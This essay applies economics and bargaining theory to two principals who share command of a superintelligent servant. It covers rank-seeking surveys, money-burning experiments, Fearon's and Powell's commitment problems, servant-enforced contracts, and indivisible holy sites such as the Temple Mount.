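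The contest could use up most of what Alice and Bob have. If each has 500 units and spends seven eighths of them on a grander statue, each is left with 62.5 units, and still only one of them is ahead. Both are still 125 times richer than before the thousandfold growth, when they had half a unit each, but together they have spent 875 of their 1,000 units. A coin toss could have decided the winner without that spending, though it might not satisfy them if an honour loses its worth when people know that the winner got it by luck.

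### How many people choose rank over income

Three doublings is an invented figure, and evidence suggests that most real people care less about rank than that. The best-known survey is by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), who asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they would be poorer but earn more than others.

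A larger survey found fewer people willing to do this. In *Revisiting Positional Choice* (2024), Behringer, Endres and van Treeck asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between €3,000 a month when others get €2,000 and €4,000 when others get €6,000. Respondents could also say they had no preference. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, even though this would cost them a quarter of their income rather than half. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose to be ahead, which suggests that the question measures concern about rank.

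Whether people choose to be ahead of others or to have a higher absolute level depends a great deal on the good. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post about this research, quotes Solnick and Hemenway's 1998 finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. In their 2005 survey, health and safety were near the bottom. In Germany, income drew the largest share of positional answers, closely followed by a child's IQ. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead than chose the higher absolute level. The positional share was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt.

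Studies differ on where relative position matters most. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* found that people also care about their relative position in vacations and insurance, and that the absolute level matters for cars and houses, which many had thought highly positional. Still, a shared servant could probably improve everyone's health, safety and free time without much complaint that a neighbour had gained too. It would have more trouble satisfying parents who each want their own child to be the cleverest in the class.

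The two-world question offers only worlds where you are ahead or behind. Someone who would happily earn the same as everyone else, but hates being behind, has to choose the world where they are ahead and so looks like a status seeker. *Greed and Social Preferences* (Macko, 2025) added equal outcomes to the choices for 11 goods. Among its 137 participants, the greedier ones leaned more towards options that gave them a personal advantage, whether absolute or relative. The missing option matters a lot for two principals, because a servant can make Alice and Bob equal but can't put each above the other.

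Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, measured how strong the preference is instead of counting answers. They asked 4,934 Americans to choose between imaginary situations. In the main version, the situations differed in the person's own income, the average income and what others believed the person earned. To discourage answers meant to make a good impression, they paid participants for correctly predicting what most people would choose. On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.164% of their own income to lower their peers' average income by 1%.

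That is a modest amount. If we ignore how others see her, a person gains about as much when everyone's income rises by 1% as when hers alone rises by 0.84%. If this held for much larger changes, growth would keep most of its value even when everyone shared it. But Bottan and colleagues only used incomes from $10,000 to $60,000, and their result is an average across participants with opposing preferences. Some would pay to make their peers poorer, and others would pay to make them richer, perhaps because rich neighbours can support better public services.

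Bottan and colleagues estimate that privately knowing you are richer is at most 19.3% as important as having others think so. Participants would give up 0.259% of their income to have others believe that it was 1% higher. But when asked directly about their own preferences, without a reward, the average participant preferred to look poorer, which Bottan and colleagues attribute to a taboo against vanity. A servant that just asked Alice how much she cared about her standing might therefore get a misleadingly modest answer.

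Concern about rank can also change how people use their time. In *Keeping Up by Working More* (Obst, 2025), university students chose repeatedly between higher income and shorter working hours. When the choice didn't affect their relative income, 36% chose the money, compared with 47% when choosing free time could leave them behind others. If everyone works longer for that reason, they all lose leisure without getting ahead of one another.

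### Paying to make others poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested the same motive with real money instead of survey questions about imaginary worlds. They put 116 people into groups of four who couldn't see each other. Everyone won or lost money in a series of bets, but two members of each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then pay 2 to 25 pence for each pound of other players' money they wanted to destroy. Nobody could gain money by doing this.

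Even so, 62.5% of the players destroyed some of the others' earnings, and the average player lost 48.7% of their own. Raising the price of doing so from 2 to 10 pence made no clear difference. At 25 pence, people destroyed less, but about as many still destroyed some. Most hit the richest player at least as hard as anyone else.

This looks like strong evidence that people will pay to bring down those above them, though envy of rank wasn't the only motive. Poorer players destroyed unearned gifts more heavily than money won from bets, so they seem to have cared about fairness. The players who had received gifts didn't make this distinction, and Zizzo and Oswald suspect that some were retaliating in advance. One of them, who had also won the most, expected to have money destroyed by the others and destroyed theirs first.

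Newer work finds that fear of attack explains most of this behaviour. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, gave each of 300 students 60 Czech crowns and let them destroy 30 of a partner's crowns at no cost. They also asked what each student would do if the partner had chosen to destroy money and if not. In another round, the student had 30 crowns and faced a partner who had 60 but could do nothing.

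Only 1.7% of the students destroyed money every time. Another 6% copied a partner's choice but also destroyed money belonging to the richer partner who had no say, so inequality itself seems to have bothered them. The largest group of destroyers, 45% of all students, would destroy money only if their partner did, and 45.3% never destroyed any. The partners had equal amounts in the main game, whereas Zizzo and Oswald had created a visible injustice, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing. But few students destroyed a partner's money even when the partner had twice as much as they did.

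If principals resemble these students, a shared servant could prevent much of the damage. Alice and Bob could jointly order it to stop either of them from destroying the other's wealth. That would remove the reason to strike first, though it would not satisfy a principal who actually wanted the other to be poorer.

### Competing on separate ladders

People can also avoid fighting over one ranking by caring about different ones. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people base their self-esteem on how they compare with others along the dimensions they think important. In his example, a man in an isolated village sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else there sinks one. He thinks he is very good until a professional player comes along. Nozick thought that equalising one dimension wouldn't end such comparisons, because people would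 move on to another. He saw a more promising way to spread self-esteem in people having many different lists of what matters, with no shared weighting.

Each new field of competition adds another first place. If Alice wants to be the valley's best angler and Bob wants to be its best climber, both can succeed. This works in the same way as their trade over the quarry and the harbour, and fails in the same way if both care mainly about fishing. A superintelligence could invent new sports and arts, and help people find the ones that suit them. Its superior ability needn't spoil them, since people still compete at chess even though computers have long beaten the best human players.

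In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), the economist Vlad Tarko argues for optimism about contests over position. Tarko accepts that these contests become more prominent as societies get richer, but offers a model in which markets tend to break up the most harmful kinds into competing hierarchies and turn damaging contests for status into more useful contests for prestige. Governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy. The argument is theoretical and depends on people being free to leave one hierarchy and start another. Joint command of the only superintelligence looks much more like a single hierarchy than a market.

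Separate ladders can also affect each other. *Segregation, poverty stigma, and redistribution in a status signaling model* (Sanesi, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) describes a society in which poor and middle-class people compete for status in one setting, and middle-class and rich people in another. More intense competition between the poor and the middle class can ease the pressure on the rich, because the middle class competes in both settings. And people may rank the ladders themselves. If everyone in the valley admires climbers more than anglers, Alice's title may not console her for being less admired than Bob.

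### Coming second in a rich world

Drexler grants in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that concern about relative status can limit how far growth aligns people's goals. But a vast increase in wealth can reduce the problem, because everyone could then have a high standard of living even if wealth were very unequal.

The example of the three doublings supports this up to a point. Suppose Alice is first today with one unit of wealth. If the valley's growth makes Bob first and her second, she loses three doublings of value, so she is better off overall if her own wealth grows more than eightfold. With thousandfold growth, she would much rather be second in the rich valley than first in the poor one. But once the valley is rich, she compares being second with being first there, and she would still give up seven eighths of her fortune to be first.

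Abundance might weaken the desire for rank. People have practical reasons to seek rank, because others treat high-ranking people better and the best schools and jobs go to those near the top. A German parent who wants a child with an above-average IQ may be thinking of the job market. If the servant does all the work and everyone lives well, falling behind does much less harm. It is hard to say how much of the desire would then remain, because surveys taken at present incomes can't separate the fear of falling behind from the pleasure of being ahead.

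### When the only scarce thing is a person's time

People could also seek status by buying things that take human time. If machines made every product for free, a luxury watch would no longer be a sign of rank, but human time would still be scarce. People might then pay for handmade furniture or live music to show their rank, much as some buyers already prefer handmade goods to cheaper machine-made ones of the same quality.

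This would give people work to do for each other, and a contest over who can hire the best string quartet is far less dangerous than most other contests for rank. But not everyone in the valley could receive more service than they give. Every hour of service one person receives is an hour someone else gives, so some people can receive more than they give only if others give more than they receive.

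Payment would be difficult too. A violinist who can already have any product for free has little reason to play for money that buys only products. Most people could offer only their own time in return. Alice and Bob, however, could offer favours from the servant, such as a house by the lake, so they could get far more human attention than anyone else. They might then compete over who had the larger following. The servant could end this shortage of attention by supplying convincing artificial people, if the principals were content with simulated admirers.

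### Whether co-principals can use separate ladders

Separate status ladders are easier for a handful of rulers to use than for a large society, because each ruler is more likely to come first on at least one. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to win each of ten unrelated contests, the chance that each wins at least one is 99.8%. With five equally matched rulers, any one of them has about an 11% chance of winning none. In a town of a thousand people, ten contests would leave at least 990 without a first place.

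Alice and Bob's difficulty is more likely to be which rankings they care about. Anglers who dislike the town's ranking can spend their time with other anglers, but Alice and Bob govern the same valley through the same servant, and the obvious way for each to measure success is to compare their side with the other. They also share an audience. If Bottan and colleagues are right that being seen as rich matters much more than being rich, leading a ranking that only Alice looks at won't help her much. Influence over the servant may be the hardest ranking to replace, since power is partly a positional good.

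Whether a servant could satisfy both Alice's and Bob's desire for status depends largely on whom they compare themselves with. Suppose they are the two highest-ranked people in a valley of a million. Both have nearly everything that rank can offer if they measure success against the whole valley, but one of them is in last place if they compare themselves only with each other.

Rulers sometimes find ways to share first place. When two countries sign a treaty, diplomats often prepare two originals. Each country keeps the one that names it first and has its own representative's signature in the place of honour. The servant could treat the valley's maps and coins the same way, printing Alice's name first on those for her town and Bob's name first on those for his. Both could accept this if all they want is not to come second. It would fail if Alice also wanted her name to come first on Bob's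 coins.

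## Power over others and over the servant

Alice and Bob can each come first on their own coins, but they can't each rule the other. "Power" can mean several things, and making the superintelligence more capable affects them differently. Alice may want control of her own life, such as where she lives and how she spends her days. She may want control of other people, such as the fishermen in Bob's town. Or she may want the final say over the superintelligence, so that it obeys her whenever her orders clash with Bob's.

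### Control of one's own life

Alice and Bob can both run their own lives, as long as their choices don't get in each other's way. A more capable servant makes this easier. It can free them from jobs they do only for the money, and it can soundproof Alice's house so that her trumpet doesn't disturb Bob.

Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference implies that power over further lives is worth less than power over the first. If power over *n* lives were worth √*n*, for example, the certain option would be worth 1 and the gamble 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. Ten people with equal chances of ruling all ten would then all prefer an agreement that let each rule only their own life.

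This is plausible, though Bostrom and colleagues cite no survey for it, and a person who takes the gamble also risks losing their own freedom. A better test would guarantee everyone control of their own life and then offer a 10% chance of controlling nine other people as well. Someone who refused the first gamble might accept this one. The comparison suggests that people put their own freedom first but might still choose to control others. People who end up commanding a superintelligence may also want power more than most.

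### Control of other people

In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, the economist Ugo Pagano sorts goods by how one person's consumption affects everyone else. He calls a good positional if one person can have a positive amount only when another has a negative amount, a definition he restates from a 1999 paper, *Is Power an Economic Good?* He gives power as an example. Robinson Crusoe can eat fish alone on his island, but he can't have power until Friday arrives, because his power over Friday is the same thing as Friday's subjection to him. The table applies this scheme to the valley.

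| Kind of good | Example | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | A flood wall that protects both towns | + | + |
| Private good | A fish that Alice eats | + | 0 |
| Positional good | Alice's power over Bob | + | − |
| Public bad | Smoke over both towns | − | − |

A private good is worth making if its value to the buyer exceeds its cost. For power over someone, Pagano also subtracts the loss to the person subject to it. Suppose Alice would pay 10 for the right to order Bob about, Bob would pay 30 to be free of her, and the arrangement costs 4 to set up. If she goes ahead, they lose 24 between them. But if nobody makes her compensate Bob, she compares only the 10 with the 4. Pagano concludes that people put too much effort into gaining positional goods such as power. A more capable servant could make this worse by cutting the 4 to almost nothing, which would give Alice more reason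 to go ahead while Bob's loss stayed at 30.

Some people accept orders willingly. If Bob minded obeying only a little, Alice could hire him, and both would gain. But the richer the servant makes Bob, the less he needs Alice's wages, so abundance may leave her with fewer people willing to obey her. Inventing new kinds of command won't spread power the way inventing new sports spreads status, because every new commander needs someone to command. The servant could build artificial subjects, but like simulated admirers, they would satisfy Alice only if she didn't need real people.

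Alice and Bob could also each rule their own town. If neither cares what happens in the other's town, the servant can obey both completely, but the townspeople bear the negative amounts instead.

Pagano's account also suggests that abundance might not end conflict over wealth. People can enjoy only so much wealth for its own sake, but if wealth buys power, they may want ever more of it, because each person's gain in power is a loss that somebody else will try to reverse. Alice might have all the comforts she could use and still fight Bob for his half of the valley's income.

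### Why people who want only safety compete

Pagano points out that national security can be both a public good and a positional good. Everyone in a country shares it, but the weapons that provide it may make a rival country less secure. Pagano therefore expects nations to overspend on security, which can lead to arms races.

Principals with no wish to rule anyone could still compete for control of the servant. Suppose Alice and Bob each want only to be sure that nobody will use it against them. Each is 95% confident that the other would behave well if given the final say over the servant. Alice would still feel safer having the final say herself, since that removes the remaining 5% risk, and so would Bob. Only one of them can have it, so they compete. A more capable servant raises the stakes, because the same 5% risk involves greater potential harm.

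They could give each other a veto, so the servant acts only on orders they both accept. That would protect each from the other's orders, but it would also let either block the flood wall. They would then have to agree on which actions need approval from both.

Fear alone, however, doesn't explain why people fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, accepts that one state's attempts to make itself safer can make another less safe. But war harms both sides, so Fearon asks what stops them from agreeing on the likely result without fighting.

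### Why a deal should beat a fight

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing control of the valley's shared business. Alice's share is *x*, between 0 and 1, and Bob gets the rest. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Alice wins with probability *p*, and the fight costs her *c*₁ and Bob *c*₂. On average she gets *p* − *c*₁ from fighting and he gets 1 − *p* − *c*₂. Both therefore prefer a deal to a fight when

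*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂.

If the odds are even and fighting does 0.1 of harm to each of them, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, and both prefer any deal that gives Alice between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range equals the total harm to both, so such a deal always exists if fighting does any harm. The deal may be unfair, since the range runs from 0.8 to 1 if Alice would win nine fights out of ten.

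Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for everything and that they can divide what they are fighting over. He also measures the cost of fighting relative to the value of the prize. If the servant makes the valley a thousand times more valuable and a fight costs the same as before, each side's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 of the valley's value. A deal is still possible, but only splits between 0.4999 and 0.5001 satisfy both sides.

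Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents might fight anyway. One is that each side hides what it knows. If Alice and Bob both think they have a 65% chance of winning, each expects 0.55 from a fight, and no split can give them both that much. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army better, but couldn't prove its strength to the Russians without giving away its plans. A more capable servant, if both sides trusted it, could remove this major cause of fighting by studying both sides' secrets and announcing only the odds.

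The other reason is that the two sides may not be able to trust each other to keep a deal. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### When a concession today weakens Bob tomorrow

Suppose Bob now controls 70% of the valley's shared business and Alice 30%, and the odds in a fight are even. A fight would be worth 40% of the business to Alice, so she won't settle for 30%. Bob could satisfy her by giving her the right to write the servant's standing instructions, which would leave them with half each. Both would prefer this to a fight. But once Alice has that right, Bob's chance of winning a later fight falls to 10%.

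| | Before the concession | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's chance of winning a fight | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| What Bob gets by fighting | 0.4 | 0 |
| What Alice gets by fighting | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The most that Alice can believably promise Bob | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Even if Alice sincerely promises to keep sharing equally, she could get 0.8 by fighting after the concession, so Bob has no reason to believe she will leave him more than 0.2. She could even demand everything, since fighting would gain Bob nothing.

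Suppose the arrangement lasts ten years. If Bob fights now, he can expect the equivalent of four years of full control. If he concedes, he can get at most the equivalent of 2.8 years, and only if Alice lets him have full control in the first year and 0.2 of it in each of the other nine. He therefore fights, and Alice also ends up with four years on average. If she could have committed herself to an equal split, each of them would have had five.

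*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. If both sides care enough about the future, they can't make a deal when power is about to shift by more than they would save by not fighting. Here the concession raises what Alice could get from a fight by 0.4, while avoiding a fight saves only 0.2. If Bob's odds fell only to 0.4, the shift would be 0.1, and a deal would be possible.

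This problem arises only if the future matters enough. If fewer than four years were at stake, a generous first year would be enough to make Bob concede. Bostrom and colleagues expect more people to care about very distant outcomes once technology lets them live far longer. A superintelligence could therefore make the problem harder by making its principals more patient.

Fearon suggests that something similar contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and both countries ended up in a costly war they had wanted to avoid. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war, in which one side attacks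 because it fears the other will attack first.

Powell describes a later result of Fearon's, in which the two sides never fight if each concession changes the odds only slightly. Bob gives way little by little, and at each step he does as well as he would by fighting. A fight becomes a risk when the odds shift suddenly, for example when control of one mountain pass gives an army a large advantage. A servant could help by dividing a large concession into small ones. It could also find something for Alice to give Bob in return that keeps the odds even, as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

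The final say over the servant is hard to hand over gradually. Alice could take it over one subject at a time, starting with roads, but control of some subjects, such as the servant's own instructions, would give her control of all the others. At some point she would become able to overrule Bob, and her power would jump by an amount that depends on how much the servant can do.

When a principal is a government, its leaders may also prefer a fight that is bad for their country. In Powell's model of this, the country has two factions that can't make binding promises to each other. Suppose Alice's government would certainly stay in office after a victory but would have only an even chance of staying after a peaceful deal. Its leaders take 80% of whatever the country gets if they are in office and 20% if they are out. A fight gives the country 0.4 on average, so the leaders expect 0.32. They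 expect half the country's share from a peaceful deal, so they would prefer one only if that share were more than 0.64, and Bob won't offer more than 0.6. To prevent this fight, the servant would have to enforce an agreement between the factions in Alice's country as well as one with Bob.

### Contracts enforced by the servant

If Alice had no way to break her promise, Bob could safely concede. Forethought thinks that superintelligence could make such promises possible with "iron-clad contracts", which would work even between parties who don't trust each other. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each shoot the other in the back if it were safe. An effective sheriff would let them live in peace, and the servant might act as the sheriff for Alice and Bob.

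Existing law often can't enforce agreements about what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* discusses such agreements. Under common law, contracts over future income typically aren't enforceable, and the legal status of agreements over future influence is unclear. Forethought suggests that some of these deals would have to rely on private arrangements in which AI settles disputes and enforces the results. Major powers would need better diplomatic frameworks for treaties that share resources.

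The servant that enforces the contract over the valley takes its orders from Alice and Bob, the same people the contract binds. Bob was going to give Alice the sole right to rewrite those orders, which would let her cancel the contract. A more capable servant wouldn't help, because it would cancel the contract as competently as it had enforced it. So the dispute moves from how to share the valley to who may change the servant's orders. A second contract about that right would have the same weakness if Alice could cancel it too.

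They can escape this by requiring both principals to agree to any change. That would hold Bob to Critch and Russell's cake bet after he had lost it, because Alice wouldn't agree to cancel it. The same rule would protect Bob if he gave Alice a larger say over the valley's daily business, as long as he kept his veto over changes to the contract.

Joint consent leaves some conflicts unresolved. It favours whoever gains from the existing orders, because that person can refuse every change. The parties may also disagree about what the orders mean. If the contract promises Bob "half the valley's income" and the servant invents something nobody has thought of, Bob and the other party may disagree about whether it counts as income. Even a superintelligence can't find the answer in the contract if they never decided what they meant by "income".

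Forethought also notes that what people get from a bargain depends heavily on how much power each has beforehand and on what happens if they don't agree. If Alice has a 90% chance of winning a fight on the day they sign, she can insist on at least 0.8, and perfect enforcement would then keep Bob at 0.2 or less for as long as the contract lasts. Being strong on that day becomes much more valuable, so better enforcement can prevent later fights and still give both sides more reason to compete before they sign.

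### Making each side secure

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler suggests a different solution, in which neither side needs to trust the other because neither can attack successfully. He asserts that defences can be stable even between parties with very unequal resources, so one party's resources need not threaten the other. Drexler calls this central to the hope that nearly everyone can gain from advanced AI, but leaves the full argument for later.

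Fearon's model shows why secure defences would help. Suppose a fight still costs each side 0.1, and whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Alice and Bob can then each expect 0.55 from attacking first. No split gives both of them that much, so at least one always gains by attacking. If an attacker wins only 30% of the time, attacking is worth 0.2. Neither then has a reason to attack under any split that gives Alice between 0.2 and 0.8, so they could disagree about a great deal without fighting.

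The defences also have to be cheap. Powell points out that a country may attack to escape the cost of standing guard for ever. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. If guarding against Bob costs Alice 0.15 a year, an equal peace leaves her with 0.35. She would do better to fight once for 0.4 and never stand guard again. If the servant cuts that cost to 0.02, peace leaves her with 0.48. A superintelligence might well do this, but it might also make attacking cheaper, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

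Drexler's idea fits rivals with separate defences better than it fits two people who share a servant. If the servant runs all the defences in the valley, whoever has the final say can order it to lower them. Alice and Bob could each have defences that obey only their owner, which would do much to secure control of their own lives. But they would then be dividing command of the most important machines instead of sharing it, and this still wouldn't satisfy a principal who wanted to rule the other.

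### Orders that nobody can change

Alice and Bob could also agree to make some orders permanent. They might tell the servant never to help either of them imprison the other, and to ignore any later order to do so, even one they give together. Neither of them could then change that order, so they would have no reason to compete for the right to change it. But the servant would have to refuse some of their joint orders, so it would no longer carry out every order it could.

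This protects them from being pressured to accept changes, which joint consent doesn't. If changes need both signatures, Alice can try to pressure Bob into signing, but she has nothing to gain by pressing him if no signature can change the order. Forethought doubts that the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented harmful threats, or that such a system would be stable. A later section discusses threats.

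The drawback of a permanent contract is that they can't correct their mistakes. Suppose it gives each of them 0.5 a year while it suits the valley, but only 0.3 once circumstances have changed enough that both regret it. If there is a 2% chance of such a change each year, the chance of one within 50 years is 64%. On average, the contract gives each of them about 0.43 a year over 50 years, still better than the 0.4 from fighting. Over a century, it gives them about 0.39, slightly worse than fighting. A contract they could update together might keep them at 0.5 throughout, if they managed to agree on the updates.

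The people harmed by a mistake may not be the ones who made it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that several developments, including institutions enforced by AGI, are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary by the same author, expresses little confidence that such events will occur. If they do, a bargain between Alice and Bob could govern people born centuries later, who would have no way to renegotiate it.

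An expiry date would limit the damage but bring back part of the commitment problem. If Bob knows that his chance of winning a fight will be 0.1 when the contract ends in ten years, he knows that Alice can then demand nearly everything. He may accept ten good years, or he may fight while the odds are still even.

Some permanent orders would be much less likely to cause regret than others. Alice and Bob are unlikely ever to both regret a ban on imprisoning each other, but they could easily come to regret a fixed division of the valley's income or a rule about which of them appoints the judges. They could therefore make a few basic protections permanent and require joint consent to change anything else. Principals who mainly want control of their own lives would have good reason to accept this. A principal who wants to rule the other would refuse, because the protections would prevent that.

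## Land, holy places and unique objects

Permanent protections for Alice and Bob wouldn't settle which of them should have the hill above the valley. If she wants it for barley and he wants it for sheep, a capable servant can satisfy both by growing the barley somewhere else. It can't do that if each of them wants this particular hill.

Offering Alice another hill that yields 10% more barley could distinguish the two cases. If she takes it, she wanted the first hill for what it produced. If she refuses because her great-grandparents lie there, raising the offer to 20% doesn't address her reason. Dumper, in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, makes the same distinction between holy sites and assets such as mineral deposits, farmland and industrial plant, which rivals can exchange, divide or compensate each other for.

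Many claims to land combine a need that other land could meet with an attachment to a particular place. Alice and Bob might both claim a hill that has fifty acres of pasture and a quarter of an acre of graves of Alice's ancestors. If the servant provides equivalent pasture elsewhere, Bob can keep sheep there and Alice can keep the graves. This settles the dispute unless Bob's ancestors are buried on the hill too.

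The servant can also give the hill to one claimant, so only the others have to accept a substitute. Suppose each claimant has an even chance of accepting one, independently of the others. With two claimants, at least one must accept, and the chance of that is 75%. With ten, at least nine must accept, and the chance is about 1%. Two principals are therefore much easier to satisfy than ten, but if a principal is a government, it may speak for millions of people, some of whom will insist on the hill.

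### What makes a holy place indivisible

An indivisible good loses its worth to the claimants if they split or share it. The classic example is the baby that King Solomon offered to cut in half for two women who each claimed to be its mother. The political scientist Ron Hassner argued in *To Halve and to Hold* (2003) that holy places are indivisible too. *Sacred Space Conflicts* (Kono, 2017), which critiques Hassner's work, sets out three conditions for indivisibility. The place must lose value if people divide it, the rivals must be claiming the same place, and nothing else of equal value can replace it. Whether a place is indivisible depends on how the claimants see it. A wall can divide a temple physically, but the worshippers may then feel that they have lost it.

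Hassner gives a religious explanation for this in *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of the 2009 book *War on Sacred Grounds*. Believers go to holy places to communicate with the divine, to be near a divine presence, and to see the meaning of their faith in the site's design. The better a site serves these purposes, the more central it is to the religion. Some Jews tuck written prayers between the stones of Jerusalem's Western Wall because they believe God is more present there than in a synagogue. Communities also restrict who may enter a holy place and how people behave there, and stricter rules give outsiders more ways to cause offence. Hassner expects the worst conflicts at sites that are both central and tightly controlled.

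According to Hassner's web page *holy places*, peaceful coexistence occurs only at small folk shrines, where it matters least. Bowman's *Shared Shrines and the Discourse of Clashing Civilisations* draws on 35 years of research at sites that Muslims and Christians have shared in Israel and Palestine, the former Yugoslavia and Cyprus. The research found many working arrangements, some of which were falling apart. People do share holy places, but sharing a village shrine is weak evidence that they could share the most important site in a religion.

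### The Temple Mount

The Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, or Noble Sanctuary, meets all three of Hassner's conditions. It is a walled platform of about 35 acres with a rock roughly the size of a tennis court at its centre. Jews pray towards the Mount and identify the rock as the site of their ancient Temple and the foundation stone of the world. Muslims believe that Muhammad prayed on the same rock and rose from it to heaven, and they point to a footprint in the stone.

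Israel captured the site in 1967 but left a Muslim religious trust in charge of it. Under the resulting arrangement, Muslims may pray there and everyone else may only visit. Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *The Political Role of the Israeli Chief Rabbinate* describes how Israel's chief rabbis were mostly cautious, partly because of religious law and partly because the government wanted to avoid a hostile reaction from the Muslim world. They told Jews to stay off the platform, since a visitor might unknowingly step on the holiest ground while ritually impure. Jews who followed the rabbis and Muslims who wanted no Jewish prayer there could both be content, even though they disagreed about whose site it was. The arrangement has come under strain as more Jews visit the platform and pray there.

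A superintelligence might disturb this balance just by working out exactly where the Temple had stood. Rabbis could then mark off the forbidden ground and let Jews walk on the rest. But more Jewish visitors would alarm many Muslims, and anyone who hoped to rebuild the Temple would know where to build it.

Negotiators have tried to divide control of the area. At the Camp David summit in July 2000, Ehud Barak became the first Israeli prime minister to consider dividing Jerusalem again, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Jerusalem in International Diplomacy* (2001). Kono, citing Hassner, writes that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat ended a discussion at the summit because Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had called the site the Temple Mount. That December, President Clinton proposed Palestinian sovereignty over the platform and Israeli sovereignty over the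 Western Wall, with alternative formulas for the ground behind the wall and beneath the platform. A superintelligence looking for joint options would probably try something similar, but the two sides never reached an agreement.

Breger (2021) describes an attitude that would make any such formula fail. Many people on both sides see anything less than absolute control as worthless, and some believers feel that their holy ground stops being holy if the other side even sets foot on it. If Alice and Bob both felt this way about the hill, the servant could satisfy at most one of them.

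### Whether politics can make a place divisible again

Fearon doubts that disputes are indivisible by nature. Princes routinely bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also bring other issues into the bargain, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. A dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon points out that the two candidates could in principle have alternated year by year, though this would have broken too many conventions to work in practice. He thinks domestic politics of this kind is usually what prevents rivals from dividing what they are fighting over.

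Powell argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. In the earlier example of a fight at even odds, fighting was worth 0.4 to each side. A coin toss for the hill is worth 0.5, so both sides prefer the toss, even though neither would accept half a hill. But if Bob loses the toss he has nothing, so he would rather fight, which is still worth 0.4 to him. The servant could keep the peace by enforcing the result, but this wouldn't satisfy Bob. Some believers would also refuse to stake holy ground on a coin toss.

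In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), the political scientist Stacie Goddard says that leaders make territory indivisible through the arguments they use. In her account, they choose these arguments for short-term advantage, with unintended consequences. Some arguments let each side recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others lock both sides into their positions. If Alice says she needs the hill because her town drinks from its spring, Bob can accept that and still want the summit. If she wins an election by saying that Bob's people are trespassers on every inch of it, she can hardly offer him the summit afterwards. A servant could warn her about this before she makes that claim.

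Hassner objects that if people could easily make and unmake indivisible issues, nobody could predict which places would cause conflict, yet we often can. Monica Toft, another political scientist, sees no reason to think that beliefs people have constructed are easier to change than natural facts. These are good replies to anyone who thinks a clever speech could settle the dispute over Jerusalem, but they don't show that beliefs about land never change.

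In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Sosis gives examples of governments compromising on beliefs about sacred land. Israeli governments declared from 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed over Gaza's government in 1993 and removed the last settlers in 2005. Saudi Arabia barred Jews because their presence would defile its sacred land, but it reluctantly let in Jewish American soldiers during the first Gulf War, with identity tags that read "Protestant B". Sosis thinks people treat sacred land as an abstract idea that may bear little resemblance to the actual land, so they can keep the idea whole while giving up some of the land. He accepts that shrines and sacred objects are mostly indivisible, because a shrine has clear edges. Homelands may therefore be negotiable even if the shrines inside them are not.

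Northern Ireland is a hopeful example. The 1998 agreement let people there be British, Irish or both, and let a future majority decide sovereignty. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* (Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which Jewish Israelis learned about that peace process. Participants generally came to see conflicts as more changeable and their own as less unusual, but they didn't become more hopeful or consistently more supportive of conciliatory policies.

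### New land and perfect copies

A superintelligence could offer new land, copies, a schedule for sharing, or compensation. What each is worth depends on what the claimant wants.

| What the claimant wants | New land | A perfect copy | Taking turns | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the place produces | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| How the place or object looks | No | Yes | Partly | Sometimes |
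| Contact with the original | No | No | Often | Seldom |
| To keep the other side out | No | No | No | Seldom |

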